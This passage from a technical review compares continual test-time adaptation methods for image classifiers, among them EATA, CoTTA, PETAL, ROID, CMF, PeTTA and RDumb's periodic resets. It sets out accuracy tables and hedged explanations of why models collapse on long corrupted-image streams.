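Press and colleagues tuned β on four corruptions held out of the main test. Accuracy was highest, at 47.1%, with a β of 100, and fell to 44.0% at the default of 2,000. On CCC, however, the weaker penalty (a β of 100) did worse on average. The table shows both settings alongside a 2026 replication by Lim and colleagues, who used a different code base. All figures are ResNet-50 accuracies in percent.

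| EATA run | Concatenated ImageNet-C | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press and colleagues, β = 100 | 46.7 | 47.7 | 36.5 | 3.8 |
| Press and colleagues, β = 2,000 | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| Lim and colleagues | 47.8 | 49.5 | 39.2 | 0.8 |

With the weaker penalty, the model gained almost five points on the shorter stream and lost about as much on CCC-Hard. Tuning on a short stream can therefore favour a penalty that is too weak for a long one. The replication similarly had higher accuracy on the easier streams but collapsed on CCC-Hard. A weaker pull might explain this, but so might other differences between the code bases.

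A stronger penalty isn't always safer, either. On CCC-Medium with the vision transformer ViT-B/16, Press and colleagues got these results:

| β | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Source model, no adaptation | 42.0% |
| 2,000 | 38.5% |
| 3,000 | 27.8% |
| 4,000 | 16.5% |

This is surprising, because a model whose weights never changed would keep its accuracy of 42.0%. Pulling the weights back too strongly should make adaptation useless, but it shouldn't lower accuracy below the source model's.

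One possible explanation is overshooting. EATA applies its penalty through gradient steps with a fixed learning rate, so a very strong pull can carry a weight past its source value. For a weight with an importance of 1.5, again ignoring momentum, a β of 2,000 makes each step move the weight to the other side of its source value at half the distance. With a β of 4,000, it lands at twice the distance, and the next step moves it even further away. This is only an inference from the update rule. Press and colleagues don't report how large the importance values were, nor do they report transformer results for a β below 2,000, although their trend would make lower values the obvious ones to try.

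Adaptation also worked poorly on other transformers. Press and colleagues ran EATA with nine networks on CCC-Hard. It was more accurate than the source model for all six convolutional networks but less accurate for all three transformers. For ViT-B/16, it lowered accuracy from 22.0% to 8.6%.

The penalty also depends on good sample selection. Press and colleagues raised EATA's entropy limit from 0.4 to 0.7 times ln 1000, so that the model also adapted to images with less confident predictions. EATA's accuracy then fell almost to chance at all three levels of CCC.

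Even without collapse, the learned updates can lower accuracy. When Sójka and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10-C corruptions 20 times, EATA reached 61.6% accuracy, above the source model's 56.5% but below the 79.1% from re-measuring the batch statistics alone.

### CoTTA's random restoration

CoTTA trains all the weights of the student, the copy of the model that learns from the averaged teacher. After each update, it picks a small random share of the student's weights and puts them back to their source values:

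θ ← M θ0 + (1 − M) θ

M is drawn separately for each weight and equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues give p as 0.01 in the CoTTA paper, while Press and colleagues used 0.001 in their runs on CCC.

In the original tests, restoration helped most late in the stream. On the 15 CIFAR-10-C corruptions, it lowered CoTTA's average error from 17.4% to 16.2%. It made little difference on the first three corruptions but cut the error on each of the last five by 1.3 to 3.0 points. Wang and colleagues concluded that better pseudo-labels alone don't stop errors from accumulating.

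At 0.1% per step, CoTTA restores a given weight about once in 1,000 steps. This is the same average rate as a full reset every 1,000 steps, but the restorations are spread unevenly. The share of weights that CoTTA has not restored after n steps is

(1 − p)ⁿ

which is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, after 1,000 steps. Another 37% have gone back once and 26% more than once. After 3,000 steps, 5% are still untouched. In the long run, the average weight has gone about 1,000 steps since its last restoration. With a full reset every 1,000 steps, the average is about 500, and no weight ever goes longer than 1,000.

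CoTTA still collapsed on CCC in the 2023 tests. It collapsed again when Lim and colleagues ran it, with 9.8% accuracy on CCC-Medium against 16.9% for the source model. Restoring each weight once per 1,000 steps on average was therefore not enough to keep CoTTA's accuracy above the source model's.

A simple calculation suggests one reason. Wrong predictions may push the weights away from θ0, and push harder as the weights move, because a worse model makes more mistakes. Suppose this feedback increases the average distance from θ0 by 0.2% per step. Random restoration removes 0.1%, so the distance still grows by about 0.1% per step and doubles roughly every 700 steps while the feedback lasts. A full reset every 1,000 steps would let the distance grow faster between resets, but each reset would return it to zero. This explanation is an inference, and the 0.2% is assumed; the feedback in CoTTA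 may be weaker or stronger.

Full resets and random restoration can have different effects even when they restore weights at the same average rate. Immediately after a full reset, the model makes the source model's predictions again, so its next pseudo-labels don't depend on earlier mistakes. A random restoration leaves 99.9% of the student's weights unchanged, and the student keeps learning from the same teacher.

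Sójka and colleagues blame the teacher, which absorbs the student's errors and then produces worse pseudo-labels. CoTTA restores only the student, and does so after updating the teacher, so a restored weight affects the teacher only at later steps, through the slow-moving average of the student's weights. By then, training may have moved the weight away from its source value again.

Restoration may still have slowed the decline. When Sójka and colleagues ran CoTTA's loss on CCC with an averaged teacher but no restoration, the student's accuracy was 1.6%. The full CoTTA method reached 8.3%, but it differs in other ways, such as predicting with the teacher, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of restoration.

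### PETAL's choice of weights

Random restoration can erase a useful change as easily as a harmful one. Brahma and Rai (2022), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Lifelong Test-Time Adaptation*, propose PETAL, which chooses which weights to restore. At each step, it estimates how much each weight matters for the current batch by squaring the derivative of its loss with respect to that weight. It then restores the weights with the lowest estimates, which make up 3% of weights on CIFAR images and 0.3% on ImageNet.

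EATA and PETAL thus use Fisher information for nearly opposite purposes. EATA holds a weight near θ0 if it mattered to the source model, whereas PETAL exempts a weight from being restored to its source value if it matters to the current batch. PETAL's rule makes sense if the weights that matter to the batch have changed in useful ways. But a weight that strongly supports the model's current mistakes can also have a large derivative, and PETAL then wouldn't restore it. Because PETAL doesn't choose weights at random, it could also restore some repeatedly and others never.

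PETAL has a penalty as well. Before deployment, Brahma and Rai train the source model for a few more passes through its labelled data and record how much each weight varies. They describe the likely values of each weight by a bell curve with mean μ_i and variance σ_i². Staying close to these values amounts to a penalty proportional to

Σ_i (θ_i − μ_i)² / (2σ_i²)

PETAL strongly pulls back weights that hardly varied during the extra training. Because that training uses the source data, PETAL needs the data before deployment, but not during adaptation.

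Brahma and Rai compared several kinds of restoration on the 15 CIFAR-10-C corruptions, with the rest of PETAL in place:

| Restoration at each step | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | 16.37% |
| Random 1% of weights | 16.16% |
| Random 3% of weights | 16.51% |
| The 3% with the lowest Fisher values | 15.95% |

Choosing which weights to restore by importance worked best, and it let PETAL restore more weights without losing accuracy. But the results all fall within 0.6 points of each other, and the stream is too short to show much about collapse. In longer tests by Sójka and colleagues, PETAL's accuracy on CCC was 13.1% with batches of 64, better than CoTTA's but below the source model's 16.8%. With batches of 10, PETAL's accuracy was 0.5%.

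### ROID's weight mixing

*Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction* (2023) introduced ROID, which keeps a copy of the source weights and mixes a little of it into the adapting model at every step. In its basic form, the rule is

θ ← (1 − m) θ + m θ0

where m is a small number. If m were 1%, for example, half of any one-off change would be gone after 69 steps. Random restoration with p equal to m would have the same average effect on each weight. The difference is that mixing moves every weight a little, while restoration moves a few weights all the way. Mixing also can't overshoot, because with m between 0 and 1 the result always lies between the current weight and its source value.

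Choosing the pull strength m still involves a compromise. If the loss pushes a weight by the same amount in the same direction at every step, the weight settles at a distance from its source value of about 1/m times the size of one push. A large m limits the damage from wrong pseudo-labels, but also limits how far the model can adapt to a corruption that requires large changes.

In its original tests, ROID averaged 45.0% error with a vision transformer on the ImageNet-C corruptions, compared with 49.8% for EATA and 60.2% for the source model. CoTTA's error was 77.0%, so it had collapsed even on this fairly short stream. These results don't isolate the effect of weight mixing, because ROID also weights images to keep its predictions diverse and corrects those predictions for the mix of classes.

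### What happens when the reference moves

CMF, a 2024 method by Lee and Chang, builds on ROID. According to Lim and colleagues, it also updates the reference model with the current one. The idea comes from the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements. In simplified form, each step mixes the two models in both directions:

θ_ref ← (1 − r) θ_ref + r θ

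θ ← (1 − m) θ + m θ_ref

With r = 0, the reference stays at θ0, as in ROID. With a positive r, the reference incorporates what the model has learned, so the pull back erases less of it. But the reference also incorporates accumulated errors, because the update doesn't separate them from useful changes.

Lim and colleagues tested both methods on CCC. The table gives average accuracy in percent over nine runs per level.

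| Method | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-50** | | | |
| Source model | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| CMF | 49.3 | 40.6 | 0.9 |
| **Vision transformer** | | | |
| Source model | 54.9 | 41.7 | 14.8 |
| ROID | 60.9 | 52.2 | 14.3 |
| CMF | 61.5 | 51.5 | 1.8 |

The two methods were almost equally accurate on CCC-Easy and CCC-Medium, but on CCC-Hard CMF collapsed with both networks. This suggests that a moving reference is safe as long as most of the updates it absorbs are useful. On CCC-Hard, where most pseudo-labels are wrong, the reference probably drifts along with the model, so the model is pulled back toward weights that are already damaged. Lim and colleagues did not test this explanation by freezing CMF's reference, and the two methods may differ in other details.

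A pull towards θ0 helps a ResNet-50 on CCC-Hard, even though the source model is right on only 1.3% of the images, because anchoring restores only the learned weights. The network still recomputes its batch statistics, and doing this alone gave 6.8% accuracy in the 2023 tests. A ResNet-50 that ROID pulled all the way back would therefore still be much more accurate than the source model. The vision transformer has no batch statistics, so it lacks this margin.

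A moving reference can help when conditions repeat. On Lim and colleagues' recurring ImageNet-C stream, ROID's accuracy rose from 35.3% on the first visit to 38.0% on the last, while CMF's rose from 35.1% to 39.4%. CMF's larger gain is consistent with its moving reference retaining some of what the model learned on earlier visits. However, this stream is much shorter than a CCC run.

A fixed reference doesn't guarantee stability either. With the vision transformer, ROID's average accuracy on CCC-Hard was slightly below the source model's and varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points. A pull towards θ0 that is strong enough for one loss can also be too weak for another. When Lim and colleagues combined ROID with COME on a ResNet-50, accuracy fell to between 0.12% and 0.13% at all three levels of CCC, close to random guessing. ROID alone had reached 49.9% on CCC-Easy.

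## Does a teacher model stop errors from building up?

An averaged teacher supplies the student's pseudo-labels and is itself updated to follow the student. It makes adaptation steadier on short streams, but on long ones it mostly delays the buildup of errors. A fixed teacher is safer but limits how much the student can learn.

### Why many methods use an averaged teacher

The teacher averages many past versions of the student, which partly cancels the noise from individual updates and should make the teacher's labels better. *AR-TTA* (Sójka et al., 2023) gives this reason and adds that the teacher's inertia prevents rapid weight changes in response to noisy feedback.

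CoTTA also averages over images. When the source model is unsure about an image, the teacher predicts the class of 32 randomly altered copies, and the average prediction becomes the pseudo-label. In RoTTA, the method from *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios* (2023), the teacher labels the images in the memory. The student then trains on them, with weights that depend on how long each image has been there. RMT, from *Robust Mean Teacher for Continual and Gradual Test-Time Adaptation* (2022), combines an averaged teacher with a different loss. To the usual cross-entropy between the pseudo-label q and the prediction p, it adds the same term with p and q swapped:

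−Σ_c q_c log p_c − Σ_c p_c log q_c

Maharana and colleagues describe this symmetric loss as less sensitive to noisy pseudo-labels. RMT also pulls the features of test images towards those of the source data and can train on labelled source images if available.

A brief disturbance hardly affects such a teacher. But if wrong pseudo-labels push one of the student's weights in the same direction at every step, the teacher's weight eventually moves at the same rate. With an averaging factor α of 0.999, the teacher stays 999 steps behind. At a batch size of 64, that delay is about 64,000 images, or less than 1% of a CCC run.

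Wang and colleagues added weight restoration to CoTTA because they did not expect better pseudo-labels alone to prevent errors. Maharana and colleagues warn that rapid, severe shifts can cause the teacher to make errors, which the student then reinforces.

### How the source weights fade from the average

Sójka and colleagues argue that averaging only postpones error accumulation. Written out over n steps, the teacher's update becomes

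θ′_n = αⁿ θ0 + (1 − α) Σ_i αⁿ⁻ⁱ θ_i

where θ_i stands for the student's weights after step i, and i runs from 1 to n. The teacher is therefore a weighted average of the source weights and every later version of the student. With α at 0.999, the share of θ0 is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, after 1,000 steps and 0.7% after 5,000. A CCC run has about 117,000 steps.

They then split each of the student's updates into the step that the true labels would have produced and a remainder caused by wrong pseudo-labels. This remainder passes into the teacher, whose labels then make the next remainder larger. Freezing the teacher at θ0 breaks this loop, because the student's mistakes can no longer affect the teacher's labels.

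This description of the loop is heuristic and doesn't prove that errors must grow. Sójka and colleagues don't measure the remainders or derive how fast they increase. The shrinking share of θ0 isn't harmful in itself, because if the student stays close to the source weights, any average of its past weights does too.

### Experiments with a frozen teacher

Sójka and colleagues tested the argument by reducing two methods to a loss and a teacher, with no weight restoration or memory. The first loss is CoTTA's consistency loss, the cross-entropy between the teacher's prediction for an altered image and the student's prediction. The second, from the 2022 method AdaContrast, is a contrastive loss that pulls together the features of two altered versions of the same image and pushes apart those of different images.

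The averaged teacher used an α of 0.999. The frozen teacher kept all its learned weights at their source values but still recomputed its batch statistics. The table gives the student's average accuracy in percent with a ResNet-50.

| Loss | Teacher | ImageNet-C, once | ImageNet-C, 20 times | CCC-Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | None | 18.0 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
| Batch statistics only | None | 31.4 | 31.4 | 27.3 |
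| Consistency | Averaged | 27.3 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| Consistency | Frozen | 28.8 | 31.3 | 27.2 |
| Contrastive | Averaged | 35.5 | 22.1 | 5.8 |
| Contrastive | Frozen | 35.4 | 36.9 | 31.8 |

On a single pass through ImageNet-C, the choice of teacher made little difference. With an averaged teacher, accuracy began to fall after the second pass under the consistency loss and after the third under the contrastive loss. On CCC, both students with averaged teachers collapsed, while those with frozen teachers stayed much more accurate than the source model.

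However, with the consistency loss, the frozen teacher's results are almost identical to those from batch statistics alone. The frozen teacher kept the learned updates from doing harm, but they brought no overall gain. The contrastive loss brought a gain of about five points on both long streams.

Sójka and colleagues also tried removing the frozen teacher and using the student's own predictions as pseudo-labels. They chose a separate learning rate for each of four repeated streams using true labels, which a deployed system would not have. The average accuracy of AdaContrast, CoTTA and RoTTA was still 3.8 to 12.5 points lower than with a frozen teacher and equally careful tuning.

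### How a student can surpass a fixed teacher

A student can do better than its teacher only if some of its answers differ from the teacher's. They can differ because the two networks see different versions of an image, and because the student has to fit the teacher's labels for many images with one set of weights.

Suppose small details in 100 images of foggy buses lead the teacher to label 70 of them "bus" and 30 "car". A student that doesn't learn to use those details fits the labels best by giving every image a probability of about 0.7 for "bus" and 0.3 for "car", so it predicts "bus" for all 100. If the teacher had labeled 60 of the images "car", the student would have learned to predict "car" for all of them. Training on many images can therefore average out a teacher's scattered mistakes, but not its systematic ones. With a contrastive loss, the student can also learn which images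 belong together without relying on the teacher's class labels.

Sójka and colleagues cite earlier work on labelled data in which a student outperformed a teacher with the same architecture. In that work, replacing the teacher with its student improved results further, but only for a few rounds.

The vision transformer ViT-B/16 is a useful check because it has no batch statistics to re-measure, so a frozen teacher is exactly the source model. The source model's accuracy on ImageNet-C was 39.8%. Students trained with frozen teachers in four methods all did better, averaging between 40.7% and 43.5% over 20 passes. These are best-case results, since the learning rates were again chosen using true labels.

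For networks with batch normalisation, Sójka and colleagues switched off the learned updates so that each method only adjusted the normalisation statistics. Compared with this baseline, learning from a frozen teacher raised the average over four repeated streams by 6.4 points for AdaContrast and 5.9 for RoTTA. It raised PETAL's average by only 0.5 and lowered CoTTA's by 1.3. CoTTA's drop came mainly from CIFAR-10-C, where it reached 68.3% with a frozen teacher and 79.1% with batch statistics alone.

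### Gains and losses in complete methods

When Sójka and colleagues put a frozen teacher into the four complete methods, collapse became much rarer. They ran each method on five long streams with two batch sizes, which makes 40 cases. Accuracy was at least one point below the source model's in 21 cases with averaged teachers, but in only three with frozen teachers. All three of these used batches of 10. The table shows two of the streams at a batch size of 64.

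| Method | ImageNet-C, 20 times: averaged teacher | ImageNet-C, 20 times: frozen teacher | CCC-Medium: averaged teacher | CCC-Medium: frozen teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaContrast | 18.8 | 40.4 | 2.4 | 23.6 |
| CoTTA | 52.8 | 35.4 | 8.3 | 26.3 |
| RoTTA | 13.2 | 32.9 | 1.1 | 21.7 |
| PETAL | 36.8 | 32.3 | 13.1 | 16.3 |

On CCC, freezing the teacher raised the accuracy of all four methods, but none reached the 27.3% achieved with batch statistics alone. PETAL remained slightly less accurate than the source model.

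CoTTA lost 17.4 points on repeated ImageNet-C. Sójka and colleagues attribute the loss to the frozen teacher keeping the student too close to the source model. With batches of 10, the original CoTTA collapsed, but freezing the teacher raised accuracy to 27.6%. To save time, these runs used one altered copy of each image instead of CoTTA's usual 32. In a separate comparison, using one copy did not speed up the decline, although 32 copies gave higher accuracy on CIFAR-10-C.

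An averaged teacher doesn't always fail on long streams. On the recurring ImageNet-C stream used by Hoang and colleagues, RMT's error stayed between 68% and 77% for all 20 visits, below the source model's 82%. But the version they tested also trained on labelled source images, which are usually unavailable after deployment.

### Teachers that move more slowly

Raising the averaging factor from the usual 0.999 to 0.9999 makes the teacher update ten times more slowly. Over 20 passes through CIFAR-10-C, CoTTA averaged 78.3% with this slower teacher, 55.9% with the usual one, and 68.4% with a frozen one. By the end of those passes, θ0's share of the slower teacher had fallen to about 1%, so this share alone doesn't show whether a method is failing.

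Over 100 passes, however, the slower teacher's accuracy dropped well below the frozen one's. (The main text lists the dataset for this test as ImageNet-C, but the appendix lists it as CIFAR-10-C.) The best averaging factor therefore depends on the length of the stream, which an engineer may not know in advance.

Sójka and colleagues also let the teacher adapt during the first pass and then froze it. This raised CoTTA's accuracy from 35.4% to 45.0% on repeated ImageNet-C, but lowered it from 56.0% to 49.1% on DomainNet-126, below the source model's 54.7%. Freezing a teacher after it has adapted preserves what it has learned, including its errors.

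*CTTA-T* (2025), which adapts models for text understanding, restores randomly chosen weights to their source values, as CoTTA does, but in the teacher instead of the student. This keeps source knowledge in the pseudo-labels without disrupting the student. In a plain averaged teacher with an α of 0.999, restoring 0.1% of the weights per step would keep the average share of θ0 at about 50% instead of letting it fall to zero.

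The teacher can also be a separate model. Maharana and colleagues describe CoDiRe, a 2026 method that takes guidance from a frozen copy of CLIP, a large model trained to match images with text. The student's errors can't affect CLIP's predictions, but the method requires a second model that performs well on the incoming images.

### Higher learning rates

A frozen teacher gives the student fixed labels, but large updates can still harm the student. Sójka and colleagues tested three methods on repeated ImageNet-C with the learning rates multiplied by 10 and 50. The table shows accuracy in percent, compared with 18.0% for the source model.

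| Method | Teacher | Usual rate | 10 times | 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaContrast | Averaged | 18.8 | 19.6 | 12.4 |
| AdaContrast | Frozen | 40.4 | 36.3 | 32.7 |
| CoTTA | Averaged | 52.8 | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| CoTTA | Frozen | 35.4 | 25.7 | 17.3 |
| RoTTA | Averaged | 13.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| RoTTA | Frozen | 32.9 | 4.1 | 2.1 |

Freezing the teacher made AdaContrast and CoTTA much less sensitive to the learning rate. With an averaged teacher, CoTTA no longer had an advantage at ten times the usual rate. RoTTA collapsed at high rates even with a frozen teacher, so the teacher absorbing the student's errors can't be the only cause. The updates may have been too large for the student to settle on a good fit to the labels.

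Freezing the teacher also helped CoTTA label every pixel of simulated driving scenes that change from day to night. At its usual learning rate, CoTTA's average overlap score over 20 repetitions was 60.8 with a frozen teacher and 50.9 with an averaged one. The source model scored 58.4.

### PeTTA: slowing the teacher when the model drifts

PeTTA, the method that Hoang and colleagues propose, keeps an averaged teacher but slows it down as the model moves away from its starting point. Their two-cluster theory links collapse to a rising error rate, which a deployed model can't observe without labels. PeTTA therefore monitors the model's features. For each class y, it keeps a running average μ̂_y of the features of images that the model assigns to that class, and compares this with the average μ_y for source images:

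γ_y = 1 − exp(−Σ_j (μ̂_y,j − μ_y,j)² / σ²_y,j)

The sum runs over the features j, and σ²_y,j is the variance of feature j among source images of class y. γ_y is 0 if the average hasn't moved and approaches 1 as it moves away. With two features, shifts of 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations give a γ_y of 0.22, and shifts of one standard deviation each give 0.86.

PeTTA averages γ_y over the classes predicted in the current batch. From this average, γ̄, it sets two quantities:

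λ = γ̄ λ0 and r = (1 − γ̄) r0

The number λ sets the strength of a penalty on the distance between the student's weights and θ0. At each step, the teacher moves a fraction r of the way towards the student, so r corresponds to 1 − α. For ImageNet-C, Hoang and colleagues set λ0 to 10 and r0 to 0.001. If γ̄ rises from 0.22 to 0.86, the penalty strength rises from 2.2 to 8.6, and the teacher's update rate falls from 0.00078 to 0.00014.

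PeTTA also anchors the outputs. Its *anchor loss* is the cross-entropy between the source model's prediction p⁰ and the student's prediction p:

−Σ_c p⁰_c log p_c

The anchor loss is lowest when the two predictions agree. Suppose the source model gives probabilities of 0.66 for car, 0.24 for bus and 0.10 for truck. The loss is 0.85 if the student gives the same probabilities, but 1.58 if it gives 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The anchor loss therefore penalises the extra certainty that entropy minimisation would encourage. The source model acts as a second, frozen teacher alongside the averaged one.

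### Which parts of PeTTA matter

Hoang and colleagues tested the parts of PeTTA separately on their recurring, correlated streams. The table gives the average error in percent over 20 visits.

| Version | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | DomainNet-126 | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 43.5 | 46.5 | 45.3 | 82.0 |
| No anchoring | 42.6 | 63.0 | 77.9 | 93.4 |
| Fixed weight penalty | 42.0 | 64.6 | 66.6 | 92.9 |
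| Anchor loss only | 25.4 | 56.5 | 47.5 | 68.1 |
| Adaptive penalty | 27.1 | 55.0 | 59.7 | 92.7 |
| Adaptive penalty and update rate | 23.9 | 41.4 | 44.5 | 75.7 |
| Adaptive penalty and anchor loss | 26.2 | 36.3 | 43.2 | 62.0 |
| Everything | 22.8 | 35.1 | 42.9 | 60.5 |

On ImageNet-C, a fixed weight penalty barely helped, while the anchor loss alone cut the error by 25 points. Hoang and colleagues argue that distances between weights are an insufficient guide in large networks, and comparing predictions is more direct. But on CIFAR-100-C and DomainNet-126, the anchor loss alone left the model worse than the source model. It worked much better combined with the adaptive penalty.

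With only the adaptive penalty, the error on ImageNet-C reached 97% by the fourth visit. With the adaptive update rate as well, it was 76% at that point and stayed between 75% and 78% for the remaining visits. This is consistent with the teacher having almost stopped changing after it had already taken in some errors, since slowing the teacher can halt a decline without restoring the source weights.

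The complete method had an error of 65.3% on the first ImageNet-C visit, 59.1% on the fourth and 60.2% on the last. Its average error ranged only from 60.5% to 62.4% as the penalty setting λ0 varied from 1 to 100.

PeTTA needs the mean and variance of the source features for every class. Hoang and colleagues suggest that developers could supply these statistics with the model or estimate them from unlabelled source images. Their ImageNet experiments used the clean validation photographs, as EATA's official code does. Using only a quarter of the photographs raised the average error from 60.5% to 61.4%. PeTTA also uses RoTTA's balanced memory, which holds up to 64 images. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that regularisation can't guarantee that errors will stop accumulating.

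The evidence on CCC conflicts. Hoang and colleagues ran PeTTA for 80,000 steps and measured an average accuracy of 36%, against 17% for the source model, with no steady decline. When Sójka and colleagues ran it on CCC-Medium, its accuracy was 13.4%, against 16.8% for the source model. Their stream was longer, at about 117,000 steps, but that can't explain the gap, because a model with 36% accuracy for the first 80,000 steps would average about 25% even if it got every later image wrong. Differences in the code or settings may be responsible, since Sójka and colleagues had moved PeTTA into their own code base. On repeated ImageNet-C, though, their accuracy of 36.9% was close to the 39.5% that Hoang and colleagues had found.

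## Why does resetting the model at fixed intervals work?

Anchoring and teacher models are meant to keep errors from building up while the model continues to adapt. RDumb, which Press and colleagues proposed in 2023, lets errors build up but resets the model to its state at deployment every 1,000 steps. On the streams they tested, this schedule matched or beat every other method.

### The algorithm

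RDumb uses the loss of ETA, which minimises entropy on images whose predictions are confident and unlike the recent average. With batches of 64 images, it works as follows:

1. Store a copy of the source weights θ0.
2. For each batch, re-measure the batch statistics and predict the classes.
3. Take one step on ETA's loss, changing only the scale and shift parameters.
4. After every 1,000th step, put these parameters back to their source values.

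The name RDumb refers to resetting and to GDumb, a 2020 baseline that raised similar doubts about progress in continual learning. RDumb doesn't detect collapse or changes in the stream, so a reset can come in the middle of a stretch of fog or just after it has cleared.

Resetting needs almost no extra computation. Only the scale and shift parameters have to be restored, and a ResNet-50 has about 53,000 of these, or 0.2% of its total. When Lim and colleagues added resets to ROID, the time per batch stayed at 0.125 seconds.

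### Earlier uses of resetting

Some earlier methods reset the model far more often. *MEMO* (2021) returns it to the source weights after every image. For each image, it makes altered copies, updates the model to give confident and consistent predictions for them, and then classifies the original. The same paper compares two versions of Tent, an "online" one that keeps adapting and an "episodic" one that returns to the source weights after each batch of 64 images.

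According to Press and colleagues, these resets were unrelated to collapse. MEMO resets the model because each update overfits it to a single image, and the Tent paper mentions episodic resets for a similar reason. The paper that introduced EATA also reports results for episodic Tent, which did worse than ordinary Tent, but doesn't discuss the reason for resetting.

Resetting the model after every image or batch prevents errors from accumulating, but it also discards anything useful the model has learned. Sójka and colleagues measured 25.0% accuracy on ImageNet-C for MEMO, which resets this way, and 40.0% for RDumb. MEMO also took 508 seconds to process 10,000 small images, while AdaContrast took 25. A full CCC run would have taken MEMO about 40 days, so they stopped it after 623,000 images, when its accuracy was 19.3%. RDumb's accuracy on the full run was 37.0%.

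Press and colleagues introduced the full reset on a fixed schedule as a remedy for collapse in test-time adaptation. They describe their work as the first to propose resetting for this purpose, which is slightly too broad, because SAR, also from 2023, has a built-in reset, and CoTTA introduced random restoration in 2022.

### Results in 2023

The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, that Press and colleagues measured with a ResNet-50. ImageNet-3DCC has 12 types of corruption that take into account the shapes and distances of objects in the scene. Press and colleagues concatenated them as they did those of ImageNet-C.

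| Method | Concatenated ImageNet-C | Concatenated ImageNet-3DCC | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETA | 43.8 | 42.7 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 43.6 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 | 35.5 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 45.2 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 | 37.9 |

ETA and RDumb use the same loss and learning rate, so comparing them isolates the effect of the resets. Resetting raised accuracy from 1.1% to 38.9% on CCC-Medium and by 2.7 points on concatenated ImageNet-C, where ETA had shown no sign of decline. Lim and colleagues later reproduced the result in their own code, with accuracies of 49.5%, 39.4% and 9.8% on the three levels of CCC.

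RDumb's lead over EATA is smaller, and it disappears on the short stream when EATA uses its weaker penalty setting. But averaged over the three levels of CCC, RDumb scored 32.6%, compared with 30.8% for EATA with the default penalty and 29.3% with the weaker one.

Press and colleagues also compared RDumb and EATA on nine networks. On CCC-Medium, RDumb was ahead on seven of them by an average of 4.5 points, and EATA was ahead on the other two by an average of 0.25 points. Those two networks had both received extra training to make them robust to corrupted images.

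The results on CCC-Hard were more even. EATA was ahead on four of the nine networks, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though RDumb did far better with the vision transformer ViT-B/16 (23.8% against 8.6%). With another transformer, Swin, RDumb's accuracy was 8.0%, below the source model's 9.3%, so it had collapsed by Press and colleagues' definition. Resets limit how long adaptation can go wrong, but if adaptation does more harm than good within 1,000 steps, restarting it from θ0 repeats the harm.

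### Why a reset costs so little

Press and colleagues ran ETA on four corruptions held out of the main test, at every severity. In each case, accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, or some 200 steps, and then fell more slowly than it had risen. Resetting the model therefore lowers accuracy for a short time while it adapts again, but avoids a long decline.

On CCC, 1,000 steps make a cycle of 64,000 images, so a run of 7.5 million images has about 117 resets. If recovery takes 12,500 images, it fills about a fifth of each cycle, but the model is still useful during that time. A ResNet-50 with source weights and re-measured batch statistics classifies 27.9% of CCC-Medium images correctly. Suppose its accuracy rises in a straight line from there for 195 steps and then stays level until the next reset. To average 38.9%, it has to level off at about 40.1%, so the recovery periods lower average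 accuracy by only 1.2 points, whereas ETA without resets lost almost all of its accuracy.

This estimate ignores the slow decline and the changing corruptions, but Lim and colleagues measured a similar figure. They added resets to ETA on their recurring stream with random durations, where ETA doesn't collapse, so resets have little to prevent. ETA's average accuracy was 35.3% without resets and 34.3% with them.

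Resetting means that the last cycle of a CCC run starts with the same weights as the first, so accuracy can vary with the images in each cycle but should not fall just because the stream is long.

EATA's penalty, by contrast, acts at every step, even when adaptation is helping. Press and colleagues found that it slows adaptation, and they attribute ETA's two-point lead over EATA on concatenated ImageNet-C to this. RDumb lets the model adapt at full speed between resets.

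Resets also make a badly chosen setting less damaging. When Press and colleagues set the entropy limit to 0.7 times ln 1000, EATA's accuracy on CCC fell almost to chance, while RDumb still averaged 16.8%, slightly below the source model's 17.6%. At 0.6 times ln 1000, EATA did better than RDumb, with 28.0% against 25.7%.

### How much does the interval matter?

Press and colleagues chose the reset interval of 1,000 steps by testing six intervals with ETA. They repeated the four held-out corruptions at the highest severity until the model had seen 750,000 images, and averaged the results over every order of the corruptions.

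The last column of the table is a rough check on the explanation above, calculated by assuming that accuracy rises linearly for 195 steps after each reset and then stays level. The starting accuracy (39.6%) and the plateau (47.5%) come from fitting this pattern to the two shortest intervals, so only the other four rows provide a test of it.

| Steps between resets | Resets in the stream | Measured accuracy | Accuracy if there were no decline |
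|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 93 | 42.1% | 42.1% (fitted) |
| 250 | 46 | 44.4% | 44.4% (fitted) |
| 500 | 23 | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| 1,000 | 11 | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| 1,500 | 7 | 46.5% | 47.0% |
| 2,000 | 5 | 46.4% | 47.1% |

With a reset every 125 steps, the model never reaches its peak accuracy. Lengthening the interval up to 1,000 steps improves accuracy by about as much as the simple pattern predicts. Beyond 1,000 steps, the measured accuracy is slightly lower than predicted, as expected if ETA slowly deteriorates after its peak.

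Accuracy changes little near the best reset interval. Doubling the interval from 1,000 to 2,000 steps lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, and halving it to 500 lowered accuracy by 0.7. So for ETA with a ResNet-50 on this kind of stream, an engineer doesn't need to tune the interval precisely.

The interval between resets can be too long. Even the longest one tested gave the model five fresh starts, and because ETA collapses on CCC-Medium, accuracy must drop steeply at some longer interval.

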